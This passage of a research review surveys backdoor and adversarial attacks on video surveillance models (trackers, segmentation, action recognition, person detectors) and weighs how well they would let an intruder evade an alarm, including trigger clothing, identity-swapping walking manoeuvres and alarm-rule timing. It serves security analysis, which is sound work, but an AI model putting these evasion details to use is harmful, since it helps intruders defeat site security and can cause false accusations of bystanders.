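| BadTrack with correct boxes, DiMP | 55.3 | 54.4 | 49.6 | All except the first |

All figures are AUC, so a low number in the fourth column means a successful attack. BadTrack harms clean performance much less than FSBA does on SiamRPN++, and in two cases the backdoored tracker scores slightly higher than the clean one. The version with shifted boxes has almost no effect on OSTrack. Huang and colleagues think this is because a transformer learns from the whole search region, so it can tolerate wrong annotations, while a Siamese tracker judges each candidate position separately.

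Their paper calls the two attacks comparable in strength because triggered AUC for SiamRPN++ was 5.6 with FSBA and 7.2 with BadTrack. But the test conditions were quite different. The FSBA test had the trigger in the first tenth of the frames, while the BadTrack test had it in every frame except the first, so the template stayed clean.

BadTrack depends on the trigger being constantly present. The attack on OSTrack became much weaker when the trigger appeared in only every second frame, or only in the first 1,000 frames after the template. With a clean template, the tracker usually found its target again once the trigger had gone, if the target was still inside the search region. A person who turns away from the camera now and then would give the tracker such chances to recover.

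The attack's effect also depends on the surroundings. OSTrack tended to switch to a similar object nearby, or to follow only the half of the target without the trigger. Against a plain background, it often kept tracking the target, which still resembled the template more than anything else in view did. The attack may therefore be less effective in an empty yard at night than in a crowded station concourse, where there are many similar objects to switch to.

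DiMP, in the last row, takes several frames as input and keeps updating its model of the target during the video. BadTrack reduced DiMP's AUC by only about five points. The researchers suggest that this updating gives some protection, but they tested only one tracker of this type.

### Steering the tracker

A lost target is easy to notice if an operator is watching, but a steered tracker still outputs a plausible box in the wrong place. Huang and colleagues describe TAT, a 2023 attack that makes a Siamese tracker follow the trigger instead of the target, but the attacker has to control the training.

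Gu, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *Poison-Only and Targeted Backdoor Attack Against Visual Object Tracking*, steer the tracker by poisoning the training data alone. Their method is nearly the reverse of BadTrack, since it teaches the tracker to treat the trigger as the target, or as part of the target's appearance. The attacker can then change the box's size, its path, or both.

The researchers tested four variants of the attack on SiamFC++ and SiamRPN++, and measured the slope of the path that the tracker reported. On OTB100, a clean SiamFC++ gave slopes of about 0.03 whatever movement the attacker intended. Three of the four variants raised the slope in steps from about 0.1 to over 0.3 as the intended movement increased. One clean-label variant had little effect on SiamRPN++, where the slope stayed near 0.05. The attacker's control over the path therefore depends on both the variant and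 the tracker.

When the attack changed size and path together, the reported IoU ranged from 0.12 to 0.85, compared with 0.11 to 0.40 for clean trackers. These figures seem to measure overlap with the box the attacker wanted, because they rise when the attack works. If so, the attack often steers the tracker only approximately.

*TSBA* (Zhang, Pu and colleagues, 2026), the most recent tracker attack, is also poison-only. It poisons the data in two stages, involving both the target and the background, and computes the trigger by optimisation. The abstract reports that the attack greatly reduces the performance of Siamese trackers, transformer trackers and trackers that use information from several frames. The result for the last group is notable because BadTrack had so little effect on DiMP. Although the abstract criticises earlier attacks for being untargeted, it describes degraded tracking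 rather than control over the box, and it gives no numbers. This is weaker evidence of steering than the slopes that Gu and colleagues measured.

### Models that outline whatever the user selects

A video segmentation model marks the pixels that belong to an object instead of drawing a box around it. In promptable models such as SAM2, the user selects the object with a prompt, which can be a point, a box or a complete outline (a mask). The model then outlines the object in the following frames, using a memory of earlier ones. An operator could click on the person in the yard and have the system follow them.

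Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Attacks on Prompt-Driven Video Segmentation Foundation Models*, first tried four standard attacks from research on still images. The attacks were meant to make the model return an empty outline, as if the selected object were not there. They succeeded in at most 4% of frames, and a clean model returned an empty outline in 2.1% of frames under one of the same conditions.

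To find the reason, the researchers examined the encoder, which turns a frame into features. They compared how a clean example and a triggered one would each change the encoder's weights in training. With a standard attack, the two changes pointed in broadly the same direction in about 95% of pairs, so the encoder learned to treat both kinds of frame alike. Its attention also stayed on the selected object rather than on the trigger. The prompt makes the attack harder still, because it gives the model the object's location whether or not the trigger is present.

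The paper's own attack, BadVSFM, first trains the encoder to give triggered frames distinct features. It then trains the decoder, the part that draws the outline, to return nothing for those features. Training each stage alone produced results that support the explanation. With point prompts, training only the decoder gave an ASR of 3.9% over frames, while training only the encoder gave 94.4% but badly damaged clean performance. Separating the features was also why FSBA succeeded where the swapped labels failed.

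With both stages, the ASR depended on the trigger and on how much detail the prompt gave about the object. It ranged from 63 to 95% of frames with point prompts, from 52 to 94% with boxes and from 25 to 66% with masks. A mask marks exactly which pixels to follow, so it is harder to override. The attack also worked on EdgeTAM, a light version of SAM2 that can run on a phone, with an ASR of up to 93% for point prompts.

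The paper says that BadVSFM largely preserves clean performance, but it mostly compares its models with other backdoored ones. The drop is larger when they are compared with a clean model. On the DAVIS dataset with box prompts, the average IoU fell from 0.90 to about 0.85. A score that also reflects the accuracy of the object's edge fell from 0.73 to about 0.58, which a careful developer should notice.

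The attacker in this study fine-tunes a published model and releases the result, so the findings apply mainly to downloaded weights. None of the four standard attacks was designed for promptable models, so their failure does not prove that poisoning alone is harmless. Every frame of the triggered test videos carried the trigger, so the study did not test whether a brief trigger could corrupt the model's memory and affect later frames. The researchers also tried everyday objects as triggers and reached an ASR of 91 to 94%, but they inserted the objects digitally.

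### Models that label actions

An action recognition model gives a whole clip one label, such as "running" or "fighting". A backdoor could make it label a fight as something harmless. Attack success rate (ASR) in this field is measured as a share of clips.

The first study, by Shihao Zhao and colleagues in 2020, used a clean-label attack with a pattern computed to mislead the model on any video. According to Hammoud and colleagues, Zhao's team concluded that backdoor attacks from image research work less well on video. Li, Zhong and colleagues note that the attack needed the trigger in every frame and was tested only with digital edits.

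Hammoud and colleagues dispute the pessimistic conclusion, arguing that the earlier comparison covered only visible patches on correctly labeled clips. In their experiments, the attacker trains the model and changes the labels of the poisoned clips. They adapted five image attacks to an action recognition model called I3D and tested them on three datasets. The ASR ranged from 87% to nearly 100% when the trigger was the same in every frame, and from 95% to 100% when it changed from frame to frame. Clean accuracy stayed within three points of the clean model's and was sometimes higher.

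The disagreement is mostly about the attacker's access. In a clean-label attack on action recognition, the model can already learn the label from the action itself, which makes it harder to teach the model to rely on the trigger. BadTrack avoids this difficulty because the tracker's training software assigns the label "background" automatically, so the attacker doesn't need to falsify any annotations.

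In most of these tests, Hammoud and colleagues added the trigger to every frame that the model received, so frame sampling could not remove it. They also propose three triggers that occur naturally in video: lag, motion blur and compression glitches. They report that defences from image research have limited effect, especially against these natural triggers. Such a trigger would look innocent to anyone inspecting the training clips. But cameras routinely produce blur and glitches, so the backdoor might often activate by accident. This conflicts with Vassilev and colleagues' advice that a trigger should be rare in normal operation.

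*Temporal-Distributed Backdoor Attack Against Video Based Action Recognition* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes an attack that spreads the trigger over the whole clip to evade defences that examine frames one by one. The attacker treats the clip as a combination of simple waves that extend through space and time, and slightly changes the strength of some of them. Each pixel changes very little, and no single frame contains the complete trigger.

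They poisoned the training data of four models on three datasets. The attack success rate (ASR) was at least 95% in ten of the twelve combinations and 85% in the lowest. Clean accuracy fell by 0.3 to 7.6 points, and by less than 5 in most cases. To imitate an attacker who does not know how the model samples frames, they added the trigger to 32-frame clips, then kept only 16 frames. One model's ASR was still 96.4%, compared with 96.9% without this step. A trigger that extends over the whole clip can evidently survive the loss of half its frames, unlike one confined to a single moment.

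The backdoor was also less specific than the researchers intended, because changes to waves that they had not used in training could activate it too. They call this effect collateral damage. All the attacks aimed to give every kind of clip the same false label, which is simpler than mislabeling only clips of fights.

An intruder at a guarded site cannot carry this trigger into the yard, because it consists of coordinated pixel changes throughout the clip. The attacker would have to alter the live feed during the intrusion, and someone able to do that could instead substitute footage of an empty yard. Compression might also erase faint changes made before the camera compresses the video.

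### From single models to a surveillance pipeline

None of these studies plants a backdoor in a complete multi-object surveillance pipeline. Li, Zhong and colleagues write that their formulation extends easily to several objects, but in their experiments the trackers follow one object at a time. There is good reason to doubt that results for single-object trackers carry over to such pipelines.

The Kalman filter and overlap matching in basic tracking-by-detection have no trained weights, so FSBA and BadTrack cannot target them, and a backdoor would have to be in the detector. Trackers that also compare appearance contain a trained network, and a backdoor that separated its features might give a person a new identity number after they pass behind someone else. Adversarial attacks have caused identity switches in unaltered trackers, which makes this plausible but does not show that a backdoor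 would have the same effect.

When a single-object tracker drifts, its search region drifts with it, so the error can persist. A multi-object system examines the whole frame every time, so if it loses track of a person, it can start a new track as soon as the detector finds them again. A rule about entering the yard would still apply to the new track. In this respect, experiments on single-object trackers probably exaggerate the danger.

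In another respect they may understate it, because a new track is easier to disrupt than an established one. Suppose a system needs three detections in a row to start a track and keeps an established track through up to 30 missed frames. A backdoored detector misses the intruder in every third frame. If the misses begin as the intruder enters the picture, the system never establishes a track, even though the detector finds the intruder in two thirds of the frames. If they begin a second later, the track already exists and continues without a break, although the ASR over frames is the same.

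The studies above also do not test video anomaly detectors, which learn from footage of normal activity and give a high score to anything that departs from it. The closest evidence comes from action recognition, and it is relevant to modules that look for a specific event, such as the violence detector in Dumitru and Spînu's system. However, an anomaly detector often has no list of labels, so an attacker could not choose a false one and would instead have to keep an abnormal event's score below the alarm threshold. If the site trains the model on its own recordings, the attacker would also need to insert altered footage into them or stage the trigger in front of the cameras during recording.

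## Staged tests with real cameras and physical triggers

In a staged test, researchers wear, carry or set up a real trigger in front of a camera and run the backdoored model on the recording. Distance, light and the camera can therefore affect the result, unlike in tests where software pastes the trigger into a finished picture. *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World* (Wenger, Passananti and colleagues, 2020) tested image classifiers this way and found that objects people wore or held could activate a backdoor. Detectors are a harder case because hiding someone requires suppressing every candidate box around them, in frame after frame, while they walk, turn and bend.

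### What a camera does to a trigger

A trigger appears smaller in the frame as it moves away from the camera. Suppose a camera records frames 1,920 pixels wide and covers a horizontal angle of 60 degrees. A trigger 40 centimetres wide on the front of a jacket is then about 330 pixels wide at two metres, 67 at ten metres and 22 at thirty. If the detector shrinks the frame to a width of 416 pixels, those widths fall to about 72, 14 and 5 pixels.

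*DETOUR* measured the effect of trigger size on edited pictures, using a detector trained with the trigger at only one size. The ASR (in unclear units, as before) was 87% at that size, about 70% when the trigger was twice as large, and below 10% when it was a fifth as large. For a version that blended the trigger into the picture, the corresponding figures were 76%, about 30% and about 20%. Small triggers do badly because a detector reduces the picture's resolution in several steps, and little of the trigger may be left when the network predicts its boxes.

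A flat pattern turned 60 degrees away from the camera looks half as wide, and folds in cloth hide parts of it and distort the rest. Lighting changes its colours, and strong light from behind can leave the front of a person almost black. Many surveillance cameras switch to black and white at night, which removes colour from any trigger. *DETOUR* argues that faint patterns are especially fragile because uneven light, printing or the material can wipe them out.

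Blur and compression remove fine detail. A person walking at 1.4 metres a second moves almost 5 centimetres during an exposure of a thirtieth of a second. At ten metres, the camera described above would smear the trigger across about 8 pixels. The encoder then discards more detail, usually the most when much of the picture is moving. An attacker can offset some of these losses by training the model on pictures with the same variation, and the filmed experiments differ a good deal in how much of this training they included.

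### People who vanish from detection

Ma, Li and colleagues (2022) describe their experiment in *Dangerous Cloak* as the first to use a backdoor to hide people from a detector. The trigger was an ordinary shop-bought garment. The poisoned training images were frames from real footage of volunteers, with bounding boxes around everyone except the person wearing the garment. For testing, the researchers filmed different people wearing the garment in 19 videos, totalling about 11,800 frames.

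*Comprehensive Evaluation of Cloaking Backdoor Attacks on Object Detector in Real-World* (Ma, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2025) presents the same videos and results again. It adds measurements with similar garments and discusses data poisoning as a separate route of attack. But its main figures come from the same experiment, so the two papers should count as one piece of evidence.

The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) as a percentage of frames. Some of the averages for Faster R-CNN and the retrained CenterNet come from adding up the published figures for individual videos.

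| Scene, videos and greatest distance | YOLOv3, poisoning alone | YOLOv4, poisoning alone | CenterNet, poisoning alone | Faster R-CNN, poisoning alone | Faster R-CNN, control of training | CenterNet after clean retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indoors, 3 videos, 2 m | 90.5 | 94.7 | 100 | 4.0 | 89.2 | 100 |
| Corridor, 1 video, 5 m | 98.1 | 100 | 91.4 | 1.6 | 98.7 | 67.7 |
| Moving camera, 1 video, 1 m | 100 | 99.8 | 100 | 3.8 | 97.4 | 100 |
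| Open ground, 5 videos, 7 m | 99.3 | 99.4 | 98.4 | 5.3 | 95.0 | 70.8 |
| Car park entrance, 3 videos, 8 m | 100 | 100 | 100 | 58.4 | 100 | 77.8 |
| Sports court with over 10 people, 3 videos, 10 m | 100 | 99.1 | 100 | 3.0 | 88.5 | 67.1 |
| Crowded canteen, 2 videos, 4 m | 100 | 100 | 100 | not reported | 100 | not reported |

The backdoor did almost no harm to accuracy on ordinary test images. mAP@0.5 changed by less than 0.1 points for YOLOv3, CenterNet and Faster R-CNN, and rose by 1.1 points for YOLOv4.

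Ma and colleagues say distance and lighting matter most. In the table, the YOLO models do worst indoors, where the wearer was within two metres but the light was poor. The wearers in two of the indoor videos also turned round, so the worse results could be due to the light, the angle or both.

An earlier version of the YOLOv3 attack had more trouble with distance. Its average ASR was 86%, and in one of the sports court videos it was only 58%. The researchers then added training pictures taken in worse light and from further away, which raised the average to 98% and that video to 100%. Because they measured the improvement on the same videos where they had found the weakness, the final figures may somewhat overstate how well the attack would work in a new place.

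### What counts as a success

Ma and colleagues count the attack as successful in a frame if no predicted box overlaps the wearer's true box with an IoU of at least 0.5. The attack therefore also counts as successful when the detector draws a badly placed box around the wearer, even though that box could still set off an alarm.

They also seem to leave out frames in which the trigger is out of sight. In one video the wearer makes a full turn, and in another the camera moves from behind the wearer to the front. The researchers say the detectors found the wearer whenever the trigger was hidden, yet the ASR reaches 100% in both videos for at least one detector. In a third video, people walk away from the camera with the trigger out of view. The wearer went undetected in only 5 of 661 frames, and the averages exclude this video. The ASR therefore measures how often a visible trigger works. If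 an intruder turned round while crossing the yard, the detector would probably find them for part of the crossing.

Ma and colleagues don't count the crossings in which a detector missed the wearer throughout, but their results for each video allow a rough count. Excluding the canteen videos and those of people walking away leaves 16 videos. YOLOv3 missed the wearer in every counted frame in 11 of them, YOLOv4 in 9 and CenterNet in 12. When the attacker controlled training, Faster R-CNN had an average ASR of 94% over frames but missed the wearer completely in only 4 videos.

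These counts could understate the danger, because a few scattered detections may not set off an alarm. In YOLOv3's worst video, however, the detector found the wearer in up to about 60 frames. That is one second of footage at the camera's 60 frames a second, and a typical alarm rule might respond if those frames were consecutive.

### When poisoning alone is enough

With poisoning alone, the attack success rate on Faster R-CNN averaged only 14.3% over frames, and two car park videos account for most of that. The attack reached 89% and 81% in those videos, compared with an average of about 4% in the rest. Ma and colleagues don't explain the two high rates. They also don't report how often a clean detector missed the same people, so some of the 14.3% may be ordinary misses.

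Faster R-CNN is a two-stage detector that first proposes regions that might contain an object, then labels them. The YOLO models and CenterNet are one-stage detectors, which do both at once. Faster R-CNN's first stage trains on a random sample of the background regions in each picture. A wearer without an annotation counts as background but is seldom in this sample, so the detector gets few chances to learn to associate the trigger with background.

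This resistance disappears when the attacker controls training. Ma and colleagues changed the training procedure so that it deliberately used the wearer as an example of background, and the average ASR rose from 14% to 94%. The resistance can therefore protect only developers who train the detector themselves.

A detector's number of stages only partly explains how well it resists disappearance attacks. *BadDet+* tested these attacks on camera images of traffic signs with real triggers. When the attacker could only delete annotations, 0.5% of objects disappeared with Faster R-CNN, 15% with FCOS, 36% with YOLOv5 and 70% with DINO. FCOS had the second-lowest rate even though it is a one-stage detector. The number of stages probably matters less than how heavily training weights a few false background examples, so a buyer can't conclude much from that number alone.

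Ma and colleagues also tested what happens when a user downloads a backdoored model and adapts it. They took the backdoored CenterNet, which recognised 20 kinds of object, and retrained it on clean pictures to recognise two more. The average ASR over frames fell from 99.0% to 78.5%. It stayed at 100% in the four videos filmed within about two metres, but averaged 71% in the other twelve, with a low of 53%. The 71% figure is more relevant to surveillance, since surveillance cameras are rarely so close to the people they film. The test covered only one detector and one way of retraining, and longer retraining might weaken the backdoor further.

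### Whether digital results carry over

*On the Credibility of Backdoor Attacks Against Object Detectors* (Doan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) reaches a more sceptical conclusion about poisoning. The researchers filmed traffic signs and vehicles from moving cars and drones, with real objects as triggers, and tested several kinds of detector. The usual method, in which the attacker edits the trigger into training pictures, did not produce effective attacks on this footage, although it had worked for classifiers. The researchers then developed MORPHING, a method meant to solve this problem, and report that it was very successful.

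In *BadDet+*, Dunnett and colleagues retested these methods on traffic signs from Doan's collection. The table shows disappearance attacks with the trigger at fixed positions. Each cell lists the ASR over objects with the trigger edited into the test picture, then the ASR with a real trigger in front of the camera.

| Detector | Deleted annotations | MORPHING | Added penalty, control of training |
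|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS | 59% → 15% | 13% → 15% | 94% → 60% |
| Faster R-CNN | 4% → 1% | 13% → 8% | 95% → 62% |
| DINO | 94% → 70% | 64% → 55% | 98% → 85% |
| YOLOv5 | 65% → 36% | 54% → 51% | 93% → 66% |

These results mostly support Doan's scepticism. Deleting annotations was much less effective in front of a camera, and DINO was the only detector on which more than half of the objects still disappeared. MORPHING lost much less of its effect, so it seems to narrow the gap, but it was weak to begin with in this test. Dunnett and colleagues had adapted it to hide any kind of object rather than one chosen kind, and they were comparing it with their own attack. MORPHING may well do better in its original form.

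With the plain method from *BadDet*, digital poisoning carried over to real objects for relabelling on two of the four detectors, DINO and YOLOv5. The general claim by Doan and colleagues that it fails in the real world is therefore too strong. The four detectors reported the attacker's label for 80 to 94% of the real objects with triggers, but FCOS also reported the true label for 81% of these objects and Faster R-CNN for 99%, usually in a duplicate box. DINO and YOLOv5 reported the true label for only 22%.

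The added penalty, which suppresses the true label in edited pictures, was also less effective in camera images. With FCOS, 7% of objects kept their true label in edited pictures, compared with 44% in camera images, so an alarm rule for that label would have worked for nearly half of the objects on camera.

Differences in the training pictures probably explain why Ma's team got an ASR of nearly 100% on film from poisoned data alone, while a method in Doan's experiments failed. Ma's poisoned pictures came from real footage of people wearing the garment, so the lens, the light and the folds had already altered the trigger. The method that failed for Doan uses triggers added by software. *CIS-BA* fits this explanation, since its training photographs showed real objects in the chosen relation and its attacks also had a high ASR on film.

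The settings also differ. Ma's wearers were mostly large in the picture and within ten metres of the camera, while Doan's cameras were on cars and drones. The disappearance demonstrations that Doan and colleagues list online are all of traffic signs, so we cannot tell from them how well MORPHING would hide a person.

Both studies found that a physical trigger can work, and that the attack's success depends on the training procedure as well as the trigger. Neither shows how well an attack transfers when the training and test footage come from unrelated sources. Ma's team used different wearers for training and testing, but filmed all the footage itself. An attacker who supplies poisoned data to a distant developer would not normally know which cameras the detector will use.

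### Weather, heat and tracking

Qian, Ji and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Backdoor Attacks on Object Detection in Real World*, designed an attack to keep working as conditions change. They criticise earlier methods for keeping the trigger the same size at every distance and for ignoring light and rain. Their attack scales the trigger with the object's size and, during training, exposes the detector to the disturbances that make the backdoor hardest to activate. They report that the attack succeeds with edited pictures, in virtual scenes and in the real world, and that it withstands rotation.

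Ma and colleagues tested one detector, YOLOv5, and their attack requires control of its training. Most of their videos show a single person, and they did not try the trigger on different wearers or in a crowd. They published selected frames but no full videos, which makes the success rate hard to check. The study is useful evidence that an attacker can prepare for bad weather, but weaker evidence of how often the preparation works.

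A thermal camera measures heat instead of visible light, so darkness and shadows affect it much less. In *Physical Backdoor*, Yin, Lou and colleagues (2024) showed that detectors for thermal images can also contain backdoors. They tested one attack on the object carrying the trigger and another on objects within a certain distance of it. The attack success rate (ASR) was up to 98.2% on edited images and up to 98.4% on thermal camera footage from a traffic intersection and a car park.

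The two figures are remarkably close, given how much less effective the disappearance attacks in *BadDet+* were on camera. However, both are best results, not averages, so they don't show how much less effective the attack is in ordinary use. The trigger's temperature affected success more than its size, material or concealment did. Weather and time of day would presumably affect such a trigger, since they change its contrast with the surroundings. Ma and colleagues also note that the thermal attack altered a much larger share of the training data than theirs, which makes it more likely that someone checking the data would find it.

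There is hardly any filmed evidence of backdoor attacks on trackers. Li, Zhong and colleagues filmed two examples of FSBA, their attack on single-object trackers, and the tracker lost its target in both. This shows that the attack can work when filmed with a real camera, but they did not measure its success rate on film.

### How closely the tests resemble a guarded site

Ma's team filmed all its videos on one model of phone, in single takes of at most 22 seconds that total a little over three minutes. As with *CIS-BA*, the frames are not independent trials, and the effective number of trials is much closer to 19 than to 11,800. The researchers sensibly varied the scenes, from a small meeting room to a sports court, and had several people wear the trigger. In a separate check with five students, the effect did not depend on who wore it.

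The scenes are still easier than the yard in one important respect, because the wearers cooperated. They mostly walked towards the camera and stayed within ten metres of it. In the two canteen videos, the crowd behaved more naturally because the people around the wearer did not know about the experiment, but the wearer faced the camera almost directly from less than four metres away.

The descriptions include low light and backlighting, but no night scene. They omit the camera's height, although surveillance cameras usually look down from a wall or a pole. A steep view would shorten a pattern on the chest much as a sideways turn narrows it. The phone recorded at 60 frames a second, and the researchers did not test the more heavily compressed stream of a network camera.

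Doan's footage has more varied viewpoints and real traffic scenes, but its objects are signs and vehicles, not people. Yin's team tested at two sites with equipment suited to watching a perimeter at night. None of these experiments measured the output of a complete surveillance system with a tracker and an alarm rule, so their figures describe single frames or objects rather than the chance that a person crosses a perimeter without setting off an alarm.

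Ma's team also compared its results with published tests of adversarial clothing, which hid people from an unaltered detector in only 17 to 64% of cases. The backdoor plausibly works better because the attacker has changed the detector itself, but the tests used different footage and detectors, so the size of the advantage is uncertain.

### Activation by similar objects

A backdoor triggered by ordinary clothing may also activate by accident. Every accidental activation hides an innocent person and could expose the backdoor, so the attacker wants a trigger common enough to look harmless but distinctive enough that other things don't set it off.

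Ma and colleagues tested garments that shared only some of the trigger's visual features. The detector still found people whose garments differed from the trigger in one feature, including garments that had not appeared in training. For garments that differed in another feature, the researchers filmed three short videos, and the detector missed the wearer in 0%, 0.4% and 14.5% of frames. They attribute the last figure to the training data, which contained counterexamples for the first feature but not for the second. They expect a more complete set would reduce it, but did not test this.

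At 14.5%, the detector would intermittently miss an innocent person. Operators at many sites would probably mistake this for an ordinary detector fault, especially if their tracker filled in the missed detections. The false triggers in *CIS-BA* show that the problem isn't limited to clothing.

When the trigger is a garment sold in shops, the backdoor would hide anyone else wearing it just as readily as the attacker. How many others wear it depends on the garment and the place, and a few short videos of chosen garments can't show this. Estimating it would take long recordings of ordinary visitors, with a clean detector run on the same footage to separate accidental activations from normal misses.

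## Experiments with attacks that leave the model unaltered

An attacker who played no part in making a model can still exploit its existing errors. Such attacks are the right baseline for judging backdoors, because a backdoor adds risk only if it does something they cannot or does the same thing more reliably. For example, an intruder could wear a pattern that the detector misses, cause the tracker to mix up people's identities, or have someone alter the video before it reaches any model.

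### Patterns that hide a person

An adversarial patch is a printed pattern that makes a detector miss the person carrying it. To make one, researchers add a patch to many pictures of people and use an algorithm to adjust its colours so that the detector's average confidence that it has found a person is as low as possible. The detector's weights stay fixed throughout. The algorithm needs the weights of some detector, but these can come from a public model instead of the one at the site.

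Dela Cruz and colleagues trace such attacks on surveillance cameras back to a wearable patch that Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé published in 2019. Huang, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *AdvSerial*, retested that patch in simulation. It hid people from YOLOv2, a detector from 2017, in 53% of pictures, while a plain white patch did so in 17%. It had very little effect on three detectors released between 2023 and 2025, which still found 92 to 97% of the people.

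Yan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models*, tried to improve on the older patch by attacking the confidence scores, the positions of the boxes and NMS at once. They edited patches into photographs and tested eight detectors. They counted each detector's output on the unedited photographs as correct, so every detector started with an mAP of 100. On INRIA, a collection of pedestrian photographs, the new patch lowered mAP to 0.9 for YOLOv2 and 28.4 for Faster R-CNN, compared with 5.7 and 39.4 for the 2019 patch. However, part of the fall may come from misplaced boxes, which this attack also tries to cause, and a misplaced box can still set off an alarm.

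The paper also reports that patches transfer well to detectors other than the one used to make them, but its text and table contradict each other about which axis lists the attacked detectors. The text is more plausible, because if the table's labels were right, patches made for YOLOv2 would defeat YOLOv4 far better than patches made for YOLOv4 itself. If the text is right, patches made for other detectors reduced YOLOv9's mAP to between 15 and 26, compared with 7 for a patch made for YOLOv9.

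Yan's team filmed its volunteers from 0.5 to 1.5 metres away, with 20 trials per condition, and reported the success rates only in a chart. Few surveillance cameras film people from so close, so these trials provide little evidence of how well the attack would work at typical surveillance distances.

Huang and colleagues tested their attack under much more realistic conditions. They computed a pattern for whole garments and filmed the wearers from up to 30 metres away with a surveillance camera mounted 3 metres up indoors and 5 metres up outdoors. A small version of YOLOv5 missed the wearer in 392 of 525 pictures (about 75%). The researchers counted a person as missed when the detector's confidence was 0.5 or lower, so a detector set to a lower threshold would miss fewer people.

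The adversarial garment cut the detection rate from 100% in ordinary clothes to 9% for someone standing and 36% for someone walking. The rate was higher for walking because moving limbs hide parts of the pattern. If those detections were scattered at random and an alarm required three in a row, a walking intruder would almost certainly trigger it within ten seconds at the camera's 25 frames a second. Real misses tend to cluster, which helps the intruder, but in simulated sequences with YOLOv2 the longest unbroken run of misses was typically only about 11 frames.

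The patterns' success also depended on viewing direction. On film, those for YOLOv2 and YOLOv3 almost stopped working from some angles behind the wearer. Two simulations in the same study gave conflicting results for steep views from above. In the first, the ASR over frames was nearly 100% for downward angles of up to 60 degrees. In the second, the ASR over pictures at 60 degrees in sunny weather was 29 to 46%, depending on which detector the pattern was made for. At night it was 54 to 79%, but people in ordinary clothes also went undetected in 31% of those pictures, so the pattern accounts for only part of the failures.

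The patterns transferred unevenly to other detectors. In simulation, with a pattern made for YOLOv2, YOLOv8 still detected 64% of the people, YOLOv10 67% and YOLOv12 92%. YOLOv12 detected 93 to 98% with seven older patterns, so none of the patterns the researchers tried transferred well to it. The paper gives conflicting results for Faster R-CNN. One table gives the YOLOv2 pattern a success rate of 79%, while the text gives a rate of only 4 to 30% for patterns made for YOLO models.

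### From missed boxes to lost identities

Hiding a person for a few frames has little effect on tracking because trackers typically keep a lost track for about 30 frames, according to *Tracklet-Switch Adversarial Attack against Pedestrian Multi-Object Tracking Trackers* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2021). *Physical ID-Transfer Attacks against Multi-Object Tracking via Adversarial Trajectory* (Wang, Man and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier finding that an attack on the detector had to succeed at least 98% of the time over 60 consecutive frames to influence a tracker.

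That threshold looks too strict as a general rule. Huang and colleagues tested their clothing on four trackers in a simulated street scene. The longest gap in a track rose from 8 frames to 47 with ByteTrack and from 10 to 74 with DeepSORT, well beyond a 30-frame memory. With QDTrack, which relies more on appearance over time, the longest gap stayed at 13 frames, although tracks broke up more than twice as often. SiamRPN++, one of the single-object trackers that BadTrack disrupted, was almost unaffected because it doesn't use a detector, and the clothing was designed to fool detectors.

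A tracker can also keep a box around everyone and still confuse their identities. This harms a loitering rule more than a few missed boxes would, because each new identity number restarts the timer. An intruder who gets a new number every 40 seconds never triggers a 60-second rule, and the operator sees nothing wrong because the person still has a box. If two people exchange numbers, the error also affects a bystander. Wang and colleagues give the example of a suspect whose number passes to someone else, so that the system follows the wrong person, which may lead to a false accusation.

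### Exchanging identities by walking

Wang and colleagues produced such an exchange without altering the image or having anyone wear anything special. Their attack exploits how a tracker pairs predicted boxes with detected ones, which is to maximize total overlap rather than to find the best match for each person.

Suppose an intruder walks close to a visitor and suddenly changes speed. The tracker still predicts constant velocity, so it expects the intruder in the wrong place, near the visitor. Give each pair of boxes a cost that falls as they overlap more. The costs might then be:

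| | Intruder's predicted box | Visitor's predicted box |
|---|---|---|
| Intruder's detected box | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Visitor's detected box | 0.4 | 0.2 |

The correct pairing totals 0.7 + 0.2 = 0.9, and the exchanged pairing totals 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7. The tracker picks the lower total and so exchanges the two identities, even though the visitor's own prediction fits the visitor best. A better detector would not help, because every box in this example is already accurate.

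The researchers first simulated an attacker who computes each step exactly, using the basic tracker SORT as a model of the victim. They then filmed people from a rooftop, who walked without computer guidance and tried each of two manoeuvres 40 times. The table shows how often identities passed to the wrong person in the surveillance tests. The second figure in each filmed result is the rate when two people crossed paths without attempting an attack.

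| Tracker | Uses appearance | Simulated attack | Filmed, similar clothes | Filmed, different clothes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SORT | No | 100% | 30%; 8% | 32.5%; 6% |
| ByteTrack | No | 89% | 40%; 12% | 30%; 8% |
| OC-SORT | No | 92% | 27.5%; 6% | 32.5%; 6% |
| Deep OC-SORT | Yes | 93% | 45%; 14% | 22.5%; 10% |
| BoT-SORT | Yes | 74% | 6.5%; 4% | 5%; 2% |
| StrongSORT | Yes | 84% | 0%; 0% | 0%; 0% |

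In simulation, no identities passed to the wrong person without an attack. The success rates on film are much lower than in simulation, even though only one identity had to pass to the wrong person, rather than both changing places. Part of the drop comes from human imprecision and part from the detector, which produces poor boxes when one person stands in front of another. No filmed attack on StrongSORT succeeded, but with only a few dozen attempts, the true success rate could still be several per cent. DeepSORT, tested separately, confused identities in 22.5 to 40% of ordinary crossings and in 50 to 75% of attacks, so a site that uses it would find it hard to tell an attack from an ordinary error.

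### Editing frames to disrupt a tracker's memory

An attacker who can edit the video has more control. Lin and colleagues altered frames in which two people's paths crossed, so that each person's position and appearance resembled the other's track. They report a success rate of over 95% with an average of four altered frames. The two identities can stay swapped until the end of the video because the tracker updates each track with the latest match. After a wrong match, it stores one person's appearance under the other's number, so later unaltered frames keep matching the wrong track.

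Some recent trackers use a single network to follow people, without a separate matching step. For each person, the network keeps a list of numbers describing how that person looks and moves, and carries it from one frame to the next. Bouzidi, Liu and colleagues (2026) attacked five of these trackers in *Out of Sight, Out of Track*. One version of their attack uses false tracks to fill the limited number of places the tracker has for tracks. The other corrupts the lists, so that the network no longer recognises people it was following.

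The paper's main score, HOTA, is roughly the square root of the product of two other scores, one for how well a tracker finds people and one for how consistently it identifies them. The table gives results for MOT17, a public collection of street videos, and includes an older attack that floods a detector with false boxes. The paper reports identity switches as a rate, so only the change in that rate matters here.

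| Tracker | HOTA, no attack | HOTA, older attack | HOTA, false tracks | HOTA, corrupted memory | Identity switches: no attack → false tracks; corrupted memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MOTR | 58.6 | 45.9 | 45.9 | 45.9 | 7.2 → 8.7; 8.8 |
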